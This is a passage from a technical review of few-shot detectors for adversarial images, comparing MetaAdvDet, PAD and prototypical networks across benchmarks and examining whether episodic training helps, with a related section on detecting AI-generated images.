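The single-step result is less impressive than it sounds, because the DNN's average F1 in this setting is only 0.495 with one example per class, while a detector that calls everything clean scores 0.667. It is also unclear how much of MetaAdvDet's lead comes from adapting. If the master network did nearly as well before its first step, meta-training would mainly have produced a better fixed detector, and the support set would contribute little. Comparing its scores after zero steps and one step would show how much adapting adds.

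The rise from one shot to five could also come from either the extra examples or a difference in training, because Ma and colleagues train a separate detector for each setting. MAML doesn't require separate training. Finn and colleagues adapted the same network, trained on sine waves, with 5, 10 and 20 points.

### Scores on held-out attacks

The main test is the cross-adversary benchmark, where Ma and colleagues compared MetaAdvDet with the two DNNs and two published detectors, TransformDet and NeuralFP. TransformDet applies rotations and other transformations to an image and checks how the protected classifier's outputs change. NeuralFP checks whether the outputs respond as expected to small, secret changes. NeuralFP trains only on clean images, and in each test episode it adapts to the clean half of the support set. All scores are F1 with clean as the positive class.

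| Detector | CIFAR-10, 1 shot | CIFAR-10, 5 shots | MNIST, 1 shot | MNIST, 5 shots | Fashion-MNIST, 1 shot | Fashion-MNIST, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 0.495 | 0.639 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.885 |
| DNN (balanced) | 0.536 | 0.643 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.850 |
| NeuralFP | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.906 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| TransformDet | 0.662 | 0.697 | 0.840 | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.879 |
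| MetaAdvDet | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.848 | 0.944 |

MetaAdvDet has the best score in five of the six columns. The exception is CIFAR-10 with one example per class, where it scores 0.685 and NeuralFP scores 0.698. Neither score is very informative, since both are close to 0.667, and its tuned threshold also helped NeuralFP.

It is possible to work out what an F1 score allows. In an episode with equal numbers of clean and adversarial queries, an F1 of F, if it is at least 0.667, is compatible with any accuracy between

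2 − 1/F and 1/(2 − F)

For F = 0.685 the range is 54% to 76%. At the lower end, the detector passes every clean image but catches only about one attack in 15. At the upper end, it catches every attack but wrongly flags nearly half of the clean images. These bounds are for one episode and only a rough guide to an average over 1,000, but they are too wide for the one-shot result on CIFAR-10 to be evidence that MetaAdvDet detects new attacks.

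The five-shot result is better evidence. An F1 of 0.791 implies an accuracy between 74% and 83%, and even on the least favourable reading the detector catches about seven in 15 attacks. On CIFAR-10, TransformDet and NeuralFP hardly improve with five examples, and both stay at 0.70 or below.

On Fashion-MNIST, the one-shot score of 0.848 implies between 82% and 87% accuracy, and the five-shot score implies about 94%. The MNIST scores correspond to fewer than one error in 30 queries, but the doubt about image categories applies most to these scores.

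The DNNs' low F1 scores on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret. The unbalanced DNN trained on about eight adversarial images for every clean one, so it probably flags too many images as adversarial. Because clean is the positive class, flagging too many images lowers F1 more than flagging too few would. The DNN's score of 0.495 may mean that it is guessing, or that it can partly separate clean from adversarial images but has a badly placed threshold. Balancing the training data raised the score on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the other two datasets, perhaps because the much larger number of adversarial images had helped the DNN there.

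NeuralFP receives only clean images, so apart from the tuned threshold, it is attempting the harder problem of detecting a new attack without any examples of it. MetaAdvDet's lead over NeuralFP is partly due to having a labelled example.

### New images and new target networks

In the cross-domain and cross-architecture tests, the detectors had trained on every attack type, so only the images or the target network were unfamiliar.

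| What changes between training and testing | MetaAdvDet, 1 shot | MetaAdvDet, 5 shots | Best rival, 1 shot | Best rival, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: digits to clothing | 0.799 | 0.870 | 0.748 (NeuralFP) | 0.813 (DNN, balanced) |
| Images: clothing to digits | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.950 (DNN, balanced) | 0.977 (DNN, balanced) |
| Target network, CIFAR-10 | 0.832–0.854 | 0.885–0.918 | 0.758–0.788 (TransformDet) | 0.868–0.885 (TransformDet) |
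| Target network, MNIST | 0.963–0.990 | 0.983–0.996 | 0.967–0.984 (TransformDet) | 0.985–0.992 (TransformDet) |
| Target network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.946–0.967 | 0.975–0.982 | 0.935–0.946 (TransformDet) | 0.970–0.979 (TransformDet) |

The ranges cover the four pairings of target networks. MetaAdvDet scores highest in almost every comparison, though often by a small margin. When it trains on clothing and is tested on digits, an ordinary balanced DNN comes within 0.006 of it. When the target changes from the small network to ResNet-10 on MNIST, TransformDet beats it, scoring 0.972 to its 0.963 with one shot. MetaAdvDet's largest leads are on CIFAR-10 with one shot, and on clothing after training on digits.

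New attacks seem to be a much bigger obstacle for MetaAdvDet than a new target network. On CIFAR-10 with one example, it scores 0.835 when the target changes from the small network to ResNet-10 but the attacks are familiar, and 0.685 when the target stays the same but the attacks are new. With five examples, the scores are 0.885 and 0.791. The gap is similar on Fashion-MNIST. Averaging the two kinds of test would therefore overstate how well MetaAdvDet detects new attacks, which is its main task.

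Unfamiliar images also make detection harder. On clothing images, a detector trained on clothing has a one-shot score of 0.848 against new attacks, while one trained on digits scores 0.799 against known attacks. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different sets of attacks, but it suggests that a detector trained on public datasets may lose accuracy on an operator's own images, even against known attacks.

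### Speed, and what happens after adapting

Ma and colleagues timed all the detectors on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. MetaAdvDet took 4.07 milliseconds and the DNN took 1.53. The gap is probably noise, since the two run the same network and the spread on MetaAdvDet's time (±4.40) is larger than the time itself. TransformDet took 69 milliseconds because it processes several transformed copies of each image. NeuralFP took 2,185 milliseconds, much of it spent trying different thresholds.

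These times exclude fine-tuning. Excluding it is reasonable for an operator facing one new attack, because the 20 steps happen once and the adapted detector can then label any number of images. Fine-tuning time would matter more if the operator adapted the detector repeatedly, for instance to each user or each hour's traffic.

A more serious concern is that twenty steps towards spatial attacks might make the detector worse at catching attacks it could already detect, such as PGD. The benchmark can't measure this, because each test episode contains only one attack and the detector then returns to its starting weights. An operator could keep one adapted copy for every known attack, which is practical for a network this small, and flag an image if any copy classifies it as adversarial. But this would raise the false alarm rate. If 15 copies each independently flagged 1% of clean images, together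 they would flag about 14%.

### What later work kept

MetaAdvDet dates from 2019, and its three-block network is tiny by current standards. Later researchers have adopted parts of the design and dropped others.

Meta-AT, the MAD benchmark's method for making the classifier itself robust, keeps the inner and outer updates. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also uses meta-learning to make a model robust. It treats each attack as a variation to which the model should be invariant, as earlier work did for tasks and image domains. The paper also argues that meta-learning alone is not enough, because it can select robust parameters from those available but doesn't account for how well the model represents each task.

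Some recent detectors need no support set. They start from a large pretrained model, train on one attack and are tested on others without adaptation. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, results on the hardest test, TIPIM, depended considerably on the training attack. The F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 84% after training on FGSM, 89% after training on its iterative version BIM, and about 94% after training on either of two further variants. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD and separates clean images well from C&W, MI-FGSM and other attacks without retraining. C&W is the harder test because MI-FGSM is closely related to PGD. If such detectors also work on attacks unlike those in training, there is less reason to use gradient adaptation,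 which requires the defender to find and label the first examples of a new attack.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues kept the few-shot episodes but dropped the gradient steps on the support set. Finn and colleagues' earlier results had suggested that this could work. On MiniImagenet with one example per class, giving each query the label of its nearest example reached 41.1% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' detector also uses distances, but it compares each query with the average of the support examples in each class.

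## Classifying by distance to prototypes

A detector that classifies by distance to prototypes adapts without changing its weights. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a class's prototype is the average of its support examples' features. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, developed the method for recognising objects.

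### Prototypical networks

Write f(x) for the features of image x and s for the number of support examples per class. The prototype of class k is

c_k = (1/s) Σ f(x), summed over the support examples of class k

and the probability that a query x belongs to class k is a softmax over negative squared distances:

p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − c_j‖²)

Each training iteration draws an episode, computes the prototypes and the query probabilities, and takes one gradient step to raise the probability of the correct labels, with no inner update. Over many episodes, the network learns features that place examples of the same class close together, including classes not seen in training.

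Suppose there are only two features. In a two-shot episode, the clean examples are at (0,1) and (2,1), and the adversarial ones at (4,3) and (4,5). The prototypes are then (1,1) and (4,4). A query at (3,3) has a squared distance of 8 from the clean prototype and 2 from the adversarial one, so

p(adversarial) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.998

With one shot, each prototype is a single example, so the classification depends heavily on which examples the defender has. If these were (2,1) and (4,5), the same query would be at a squared distance of 5 from both, and each class would have a probability of 0.5.

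The boundary between two classes is always straight. In the two-shot example, the difference between the squared distances is 6a + 6b − 30 for a query at (a,b), so the boundary is the line a + b = 5. Snell and colleagues suggest that a straight boundary does no harm because the network can learn the non-linear processing the task needs. They also found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine distance, which compares only directions. The mean of a group of points minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to them, but it doesn't necessarily minimize the total cosine distance.

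On MiniImagenet, prototypes reached 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five, compared with MAML's 48.7% and 63.1%. Both methods used a four-layer network. Part of the improvement came from training on harder episodes, with 20 or 30 classes instead of the five used in testing. Snell and colleagues think the extra classes forced the network to make finer distinctions. A detector with only two classes, clean and adversarial, can't add training classes this way unless it divides the adversarial class by attack.

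### PAD's network and feature processing

Liu and colleagues call their detector PAD, for ProtoNet Adversarial Detection. It uses a ResNet-10, a ten-layer version of the residual networks common in image recognition. The first layer has filters of 7 × 7 pixels and is not followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring values to save computation but can blur faint noise. Liu and colleagues compare detecting adversarial inputs to steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, where the signal is similarly weak. MetaAdvDet instead uses 3 × 3 filters and pools in every block.

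At test time, PAD processes the features before it compares them. It subtracts a mean vector f̄ from each feature vector f and scales the result to length 1:

(f − f̄) / ‖f − f̄‖

The idea comes from *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019), which used it with a network trained in the ordinary way, without episodes. It raised one-shot accuracy on MiniImagenet from 56.1% to 62.9% with a ResNet-18, but by only about half a percentage point with a small prototypical network.

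SimpleShot subtracts the fixed mean of the training images, while PAD subtracts the support set's mean from the support examples and the queries' mean from the queries. The label PAD assigns to a query therefore depends on the other queries in the batch.

In the one-shot case, centring and scaling make the two support examples point in exactly opposite directions, u for adversarial and −u for clean. A query is nearer to the adversarial example if u · (f − f̄) is positive. Since f̄ is the mean of the queries, these values add up to zero over the batch. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, so nearest-prototype classification will flag at least one query even if every image is clean. With a single query, f equals f̄, and the subtraction leaves a zero vector that can't be scaled to length 1. PAD as published therefore can't label an image on its own. SimpleShot's fixed mean would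 avoid both problems.

### Re-estimating the centres from unlabelled queries

Hu, Gripon and Pateux (2020), in *Leveraging the Feature Distribution in Transfer-based Few-Shot Learning*, distinguish inductive methods, which label each query independently, from transductive ones, which use the whole batch. A prototype made from one image may be far from the true centre of its class, but 30 unlabelled queries contain information about where the two clusters lie. To use this information, PAD adopts Hu and colleagues' procedure, which repeatedly divides the queries between the classes and then moves each class centre towards the queries assigned to it.

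The first step is an optimal-transport problem. In the classic version, suppliers with fixed stocks ship goods to customers with fixed orders, and the aim is to minimise the total cost of transport. Here the queries are the suppliers, the two classes are the customers, and the cost of assigning query i to class j is the squared distance m_ij between the query's features and the class centre. With q queries per class, PAD chooses shares p_ij that minimise

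Σ p_ij m_ij − (1/λ) h(P), where h(P) = −Σ p_ij log p_ij

subject to two constraints:

- Each query's shares add up to 1/(2q), so every query counts equally.
- Each class's shares add up to 1/2.

PAD's second constraint reflects the assumption that half the queries are adversarial. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by the few-shot convention of treating all classes as equally likely, but acknowledge that it may hurt performance on unbalanced batches.

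The entropy term h(P) favours dividing a query between classes over assigning it wholly to one. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, introduced it because exact optimal transport is slow to compute. With the entropy term, the solution has the form

p_ij = u_i · exp(−λ m_ij) · v_j

and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors u and v by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until both constraints hold. Liu and colleagues print the problem as a maximisation, which would send queries to the farther centre. This is evidently a slip, since the solution they give belongs to Cuturi's minimisation.

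With only two classes, the result is simpler than the algorithm suggests. If we rescale the shares so that each query's add up to 1, the adversarial share of query i is

1 / (1 + exp(t − λ(m_i,clean − m_i,adv)))

With λ = 1 and t = 0, this is the ordinary prototype softmax. The algorithm picks one t for the whole batch so that the adversarial shares average exactly one half. In effect, the optimal-transport step moves the detection threshold until half of the batch, by weight, is on each side.

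The two-feature example shows the effect with four queries, all closer to the clean prototype at (1,1) than to the adversarial one at (4,4). Here λ is 1, and we omit the centring and scaling to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Query | Squared distance to clean | Squared distance to adversarial | Probability of adversarial, ordinary softmax | Adversarial share under the half-and-half constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
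| (0,1) | 1 | 25 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 18 | below 0.001 | 0.047 |
| (1,2) | 1 | 13 | below 0.001 | 0.953 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 8 | 0.002 | above 0.999 |

The ordinary softmax labels all four images clean, while the constrained version flags the last two. If those two are attacked images with fainter traces than the support examples, the constraint catches two attacks that the ordinary softmax misses, but if all four are clean, it produces two false alarms. The calculation is the same in both cases, so whether the constraint helps depends only on the true share of attacks in the batch.

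The constraint can specify proportions other than half and half. For example, an operator who knew that 5% of inputs were adversarial could enter that figure. In Hu and colleagues' object recognition test with two classes and 100 queries, their method still beat its inductive version when the only constraint was that each class had at least 30 queries.

In the second step, PAD computes a new average for each class, giving labelled examples full weight and weighting each query by its share, then moves the centre a fifth of the way towards that average. It repeats both steps 20 times, then assigns each query to the class with the larger share of it. In Hu and colleagues' version, the shares for each class add up to the number of queries in that class, so in a one-shot average the 15 queries together have 15 times the weight of the labelled example. The labelled example mainly starts the process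 and shows which cluster is which. Liu and colleagues print smaller shares, which would give the queries only a third of the weight in a one-shot centre.

Anyone rebuilding PAD should also check λ, because the value of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues give is probably 1/λ. They say they follow Hu and colleagues, who use 10. After scaling, the squared distances from a query to the two centres differ by at most 4, so with λ at 0.1 and t at 0, no query could be split between the two centres more unevenly than about 60 to 40. For this reason, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when λ was below 5.

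On MiniImagenet, using unlabelled queries raised Hu and colleagues' one-shot accuracy from 65.4% to 82.9% and their five-shot accuracy from 83.9% to 88.8%. The improvement is larger with one example because a one-shot prototype is less accurate to begin with.

### Where PAD's performance comes from

Liu and colleagues tested each component on the cross-adversary benchmark. The scores are F1 in per cent, again with clean as the positive class.

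| First layer | Average pooling | Processing at test time | CIFAR-10, 1 shot | CIFAR-10, 5 shots | ImageNet, 1 shot | ImageNet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | Yes | None | 66.8 | 61.8 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | No | None | 53.1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 81.0 |
| One 7 × 7 convolution | Yes | None | 75.0 | 72.2 | 67.0 | 85.2 |
| One 7 × 7 convolution | No | None | 80.8 | 87.4 | 71.6 | 85.3 |
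| One 7 × 7 convolution | No | Centring and scaling | 84.2 | 88.3 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| One 7 × 7 convolution | No | Re-estimated centres | 85.2 | 88.5 | 78.2 | 87.5 |
| One 7 × 7 convolution | No | Both | 85.3 | 88.9 | 79.1 | 88.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from changing the network's first layer and removing the pooling, which raises the one-shot score from 66.8 to 80.8 and the five-shot score from 61.8 to 87.4. All the later processing adds 4.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. The Sinkhorn step, the most elaborate part of PAD, therefore matters much less than whether the network preserves faint traces.

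The gains are split more evenly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The first-layer changes add 5.9 points with one shot and 3.2 with five, and the later processing adds 7.5 and 3.1. This is possibly because the ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images only 32, so pooling loses proportionally less detail. For large photographs, the ablation therefore doesn't support the claim that the first layer accounts for most of the gain.

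The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is also uncertain, because the starting score of 66.8 is almost exactly the F1 of a detector that labels every input clean, and Liu and colleagues give no accuracy or AUC for these tests. Some of the scores are erratic. Removing the pooling from the 3 × 3 version lowers its one-shot score by 13.7 points but raises its five-shot score by 2.7. They report no repeated training runs, so chance could explain part of the pattern, and it certainly could explain the difference between 85.2 and 85.3.

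The explanation for the 7 × 7 filter is not convincing either. Liu and colleagues argue that large filters cover a wider area and make a network more sensitive to shape. But three 3 × 3 convolutions in a row also cover a 7 × 7 patch, if each moves one pixel at a time. It also seems odd that sensitivity to shape would help a detector find faint noise. The larger filter may help for some other reason, such as being easier to train.

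PAD's first layer isn't sufficient on its own, since ordinary classifiers that Liu and colleagues built on the same network did little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. PAD's performance there seems to require both the network and the prototype training. A test of MetaAdvDet with PAD's first layer is missing, and it would show how much of PAD's advantage comes from using prototypes instead of gradient steps.

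The ablations also show that PAD would lose little by dropping the half-and-half assumption. Liu and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn step with K-means, which assigns each query wholly to the nearest centre and doesn't limit how many go to each class. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the score by 0.6 points with one shot and 0.5 with five. The version with no processing is fully inductive, so it can label a single image, and with five examples it scores within 1.5 points of the full method.

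### Compared with gradient adaptation

PAD is simpler to train than MetaAdvDet because it needs one gradient step per episode and no inner updates. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers usually pair MAML with shallow networks because its two levels of updates require a lot of computation.

| | MetaAdvDet | PAD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector network | Three convolutional layers | ResNet-10 |
| Gradient steps in a training episode | 12 on the support set, then one gradient from the queries | 1 |
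| Images processed in a one-shot training episode, counting repeats | 94 | 72 |
| Passes through the 20,000 episodes | 4 | 10 |
| Updates to the shared weights | About 2,700 | 200,000 |
| Adapting to a new attack | 20 gradient steps | Averaging the support features |
| Labelling queries | One pass through the network | One pass, then 20 rounds of re-estimation for each batch |

PAD saves less computation than the number of steps suggests, because each of MetaAdvDet's inner steps in a one-shot episode uses only two images. Those steps must run one after another, which graphics processors handle inefficiently, but over all of training PAD processes about twice as many images, through a larger network. Training PAD for ten passes through the one-shot episodes takes about 73 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 12 hours for the ImageNet subset on one Nvidia V100. Liu and colleagues timed no other method,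 so it is unclear which detector trains faster in practice.

Prototypical networks seem to benefit more than MAML from deeper networks. In figures collected in *SimpleShot*, moving from four layers to a ResNet-18 raises a prototypical network's accuracy on MiniImagenet from 49.4% to 54.2% with one example and from 68.2% to 73.7% with five. MAML gains only about 1 and 3 points. For detection, extra depth soon stops helping. Liu and colleagues tried seven networks, from three convolutional layers up to ResNet-101, and PAD's AUC levelled off at ResNet-10 and then declined, except on CIFAR-10 with five shots. They also found that deeper networks didn't improve MetaAdvDet.

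At test time, PAD labels a one-shot CIFAR-10 episode in 9.5 milliseconds and a five-shot one in 24.9 milliseconds. Re-estimating its centres takes most of that time. The full PAD must repeat this step for every batch, whereas MetaAdvDet, once adapted, can label images one at a time. Without re-estimation, PAD needs only two stored prototypes and a distance calculation for each image.

Prototypes also avoid the risk that adapting to a new attack weakens detection of old ones. Adding a prototype for a new attack leaves the network and existing prototypes unchanged, so a defender can store one per attack and compare each image with all of them, but each extra prototype gives clean images another chance of being flagged by mistake. If the defender's collection of examples grows from one to five, the detector just recomputes the average, although Snell and colleagues found it usually best to train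 with the same number of shots as at test time.

### One prototype per source

PAD uses a single prototype for all adversarial inputs in an episode. Researchers who detect AI-generated images have instead tried giving each source its own class. Their problem is related but different, because a generated image is an adversarial input only if someone designed it to make a model err, and its traces come from the generator, not from an attack on a classifier. Transfer is similarly difficult, though, because new generators keep appearing and detectors trained on old ones often miss the new generators' images.

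In *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a prototypical network called the Few-Shot Detector. They used GenImage, a dataset of about 1.3 million real photographs and a similar number of generated images. They merged three closely related generators into one class, which left six generated classes and one real class. They trained six detectors, each with a different generated class held out.

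Each training episode draws three of the six remaining classes at random, with five support images and five queries from each. About half the episodes include real photographs. In the rest, the network learns only to tell generators apart. At test time, it distinguishes real images from the held-out generator's images, using ten labelled examples of each. When it has no examples from the held-out generator, it uses prototypes made from 1,024 images of each training class and labels an image fake if the nearest prototype belongs to any generator.

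| Generator | Held out, no examples | Held out, ten examples | Included in training, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 75.1% | 80.9% | 82.4–88.9% |
| GLIDE | 93.9% | 97.1% | 99.8–99.9% |
| ADM | 74.1% | 79.2% | 97.3–98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 88.0% | 88.8% | 94.8–98.1% |
| VQDM | 69.1% | 76.2% | 96.4–99.5% |
| BigGAN | 62.1% | 82.2% | 83.5–91.9% |
| Average | 77.1% | 84.1% | |

Ten examples raise average accuracy by 7 points. Nearly half of that gain comes from BigGAN, the only generative adversarial network in a set of otherwise diffusion models. The examples helped less with VQDM, which also differs from the rest because it represents images with a fixed set of codes. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on held-out generators as slight, but it is about 20 points for ADM and VQDM.

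A single example can be worse than none. On ADM, the detector was 62.6% accurate with one example per class, while the version with no ADM examples reached 74.1%. Accuracy rose to 79.2% with ten examples per class and 81.7% with 200. The one-shot test also limits the real class to one image, although real photographs are plentiful. A prototype averaged from a thousand real images would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, and the same should hold for clean images in adversarial detection.

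The best earlier method averaged 72.5%, but the comparison favours the Few-Shot Detector even without examples, because it trained on five generators and each rival trained on one. It is also unclear how much the separate classes contribute, because Wu, Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the detector they trained with a single "fake" class for comparison. Plots of that detector's features do show images from the held-out generator scattered more widely than with separate classes.

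The Few-Shot Detector did much worse in a later test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, assembled images from 64 generators, including 20 commercial ones. Given ten examples from each generator, the Few-Shot Detector averaged 75.9%, while five detectors given no examples scored between 73.4% and 88.2%. This time it had trained on only three classes, two generators and real photographs, which gave it little practice at separating unfamiliar classes. The result suggests that prototypes can't make up for a lack of variety in training, which is also a concern when a detector trains on nine attacks.

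Fleet itself reached 92.6% with ten examples. It still compares images with prototypes, but it also fine-tunes the network on the new examples and retrains it on stored older images to avoid forgetting them. It starts from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. On eight of the generators, Fleet averaged 93.3%, while DINOv3 with similar fine-tuning but without the rest of Fleet's design averaged 91.4%. As with PAD on CIFAR-10, good features seem to matter more than the method built on them.

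However, more training sources don't always help. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* that adding generators to the training set first improved a detector but eventually made it worse, because the features of real and fake images became hard to separate. They address this by learning prototypes that reflect the differences between generators.

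Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, divide the prototypes by image content instead. They found that generated images are shifted from real ones of the same category in the features of a frozen pretrained network, and the shift has a similar direction across categories. Their detector therefore learns pairs of real and fake prototypes for different visual contexts. Such pairs could help adversarial detection when a one-shot support set contains an attacked frog and a clean truck, because the detector would compare each image with clean and attacked images of similar content.

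## Whether episodes do better than ordinary training

MetaAdvDet and PAD both train on thousands of episodes because practice with small support sets should prepare a detector for a new attack. But an ordinary detector trained on the same attacks and given the same few examples might do just as well. A detector trained on episodes might also learn to ignore the examples, in which case it would work like an ordinary detector despite the more complicated training.

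### When a detector can ignore its support set

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. In one of their examples, a network estimates how far an object has turned from its standard position. Each object is a separate task, and its support set contains the information needed to work out the standard position. With only 50 training objects, the network can memorise their standard positions, recognise the object in each query and ignore the support set. It then does well in training but poorly on a new object, whose standard position it can learn only from the support set.

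Memorisation is complete when the support set has no influence on the prediction once the query and the trained weights are fixed:

I(ŷ; S | x, θ) = 0

Here I is mutual information, ŷ is the predicted label, S is the support set, x is the query and θ is the set of weights. This can happen whenever one fixed function solves every training task. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all.

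Researchers in few-shot object recognition usually make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels. Dogs might be class 1 in one episode and class 4 in the next, so the network has to use the support set to find out which number means "dog". When Yin and colleagues gave each MiniImagenet class a permanent number instead, MAML's one-shot accuracy on new classes was only 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing and the 48.7% that Finn and colleagues had reached with shuffled labels.

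MetaAdvDet's episodes keep the same two labels throughout, so they are not mutually exclusive if one classifier can recognise all nine training attacks.

Memorisation is harmful only if a new task requires the support set. If every attack left the same trace, a detector that ignored its support set would still catch new attacks. But it would miss an attack that left a different trace, which is the case few-shot detection is meant for.

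More variety in training can also prevent the harm. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) compared MAML trained with fixed labels and with shuffled labels in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. On Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters, accuracy was 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.5% with shuffled ones. On MiniImagenet, which has 100 classes, shuffling the labels within otherwise identical tasks raised accuracy from 30.2% to 42.7%. The cross-adversary benchmark has nine training attacks, far less variety than either dataset.

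### Fixed and shuffled labels in MetaAdvDet

Ma and colleagues compared fixed and shuffled labels on CIFAR-10 with held-out attacks. With one example per class, F1 was 0.686 with fixed labels and 0.616 with shuffled ones. With five examples, the scores were 0.787 and 0.772, respectively. They used fixed labels in all their other experiments.

Fixed labels can work better than shuffled ones because the defender already knows which support examples are clean, and shuffling hides this from the detector. The detector then has to infer it, and if it infers wrongly, it labels most of the clean queries adversarial and most of the adversarial ones clean.

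A simple model shows how much shuffling the labels might lower accuracy. In this model, a detector gives every image a suspicion score, the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.8. If the labels have a fixed meaning, the detector can label 72% of queries correctly. If they are shuffled, it has to treat the more suspicious support example as the adversarial one. With one example per class, this is wrong in 20% of episodes, and average accuracy falls to 63%. With five examples per class, comparing the average scores is wrong in only 3% of episodes, and accuracy is 71%. Shuffling therefore lowers accuracy by about 9 points with one example and 1 point with five. Ma and colleagues measured a similar pattern, with losses of 7 and 1.5 points in F1.

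The model also shows that shuffling labels forces a detector to look at its support examples but not to adapt to them. The model's detector computes its suspicion score the same way for every attack and uses the support set only to tell which label is which. With two labels, shuffling adds one bit of uncertainty per episode, and a detector can resolve it without learning anything about the new attack.

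MetaAdvDet uses its support set in at least one of these settings. With shuffled labels and balanced queries, a detector that ignored the support set couldn't average more than 0.667, and MetaAdvDet scores 0.772 with five shots. Its one-shot score of 0.616 is below that limit, so it doesn't show whether the detector uses the support set. The evidence for the fixed-label version is indirect. Its F1 rises with the number of examples and changes with the number of fine-tuning steps, which would be surprising if the examples had no effect.

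Shuffling the labels helped in one experiment that resembles attack detection. Rajendran and colleagues photographed objects held in a robotic claw and trained MAML to decide whether each object was in the correct orientation. The two classes mean the same thing in every episode, as "clean" and "adversarial" do. Shuffling raised one-shot accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8%, and accuracy rose to 83.1% when they also varied how they combined classes into tasks. This result may differ from Ma and colleagues' because each object has its own correct orientation, so no general rule works for a new object, whereas attacks may have enough in common for a general rule to work some of the time.

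Two other methods discourage memorisation while keeping the labels fixed. Yin and colleagues penalise the network for storing information about the training tasks in weights that don't adapt. This raised MAML's accuracy on MiniImagenet with fixed labels from 26.3% to 43.6%, slightly above the 41.1% for nearest-example classification. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) instead rewards the network for having different adapted weights on different tasks. Either method might suit a detector better than shuffling the labels, because the same label would always mean "clean".

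### A test of what the support examples add

Yin and colleagues look for memorisation by measuring accuracy before the network adapts. If this accuracy is high on training tasks but accuracy on new tasks is low, the network has probably memorised the training tasks. Pan and colleagues found that as memorisation set in, accuracy before adaptation rose towards accuracy after adaptation, and the adapted weights stayed close to the starting weights.

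High accuracy before adaptation is good in an attack detector because it means the detector can catch attacks without examples. The important question is how much the right examples improve that accuracy. A researcher could measure this by changing only the support set and keeping the trained detector and the queries the same.

| Support set | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| None, with no adaptation | How well the starting weights detect the new attack |
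| Correct examples of the new attack | The usual few-shot result |
| The same examples with "clean" and "adversarial" swapped | Whether the labels influence the detector |
| Correctly labelled examples of a different attack | Whether examples of this particular attack are necessary |

If MetaAdvDet scored nearly the same in all four rows, it would not be using its support set. If only the swapped labels lowered its score, it would be using the labels but learning little about the new attack. The test needs no retraining, but it should be repeated on models from several training runs. In one of Rajendran and colleagues' experiments, two runs with fixed labels differed only in their random seed, yet one model didn't use the support set, while the other used it but still did poorly on new classes.

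PAD needs a different test because it can't classify anything without prototypes. Swapping the two labels swaps the prototypes and reverses every answer, whatever the network has learned. Shuffling labels in training is equally uninformative for this type of method. Rajendran and colleagues' prototypical network had the same accuracy, 32.5%, with and without the shuffling. A more useful test for PAD would compare prototypes from the new attack with prototypes from a familiar one. If examples of PGD helped PAD detect spatial attacks as well as examples of spatial attacks did, collecting examples of the new attack would be unnecessary.

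### Ordinary training on the same attacks

Ma and colleagues' own comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of episodes, because MetaAdvDet and the ordinary detectors use the same network and take the same number of fine-tuning steps. MetaAdvDet's large five-shot lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence that training on episodes helps. However, that training also prepared its starting weights for fine-tuning with small steps, and an ordinary network might need larger or more steps.

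Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison when they tested PAD. Their ordinary detector, Baseline, has the same ResNet-10 backbone as PAD, followed by a linear layer. They trained it for 50 passes on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images from the training attacks. For each test episode, they froze the backbone and fine-tuned the linear layer for 20 steps on the support set. A variant called Baseline++ replaces the linear layer with one based on cosine distance.

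The comparison also includes PACA, a published detector trained without episodes. Liu and colleagues took the trained version from its developers and fine-tuned the whole network for 20 steps on each support set. Each table cell gives the one-shot score followed by the five-shot score, in per cent.

| Detector | Trained on episodes | CIFAR-10, F1 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet subset, F1 | MNIST, F1 |
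|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 50.0 / 51.4 | 52.9 / 55.5 | 54.0 / 61.3 | 97.9 / 98.6 |
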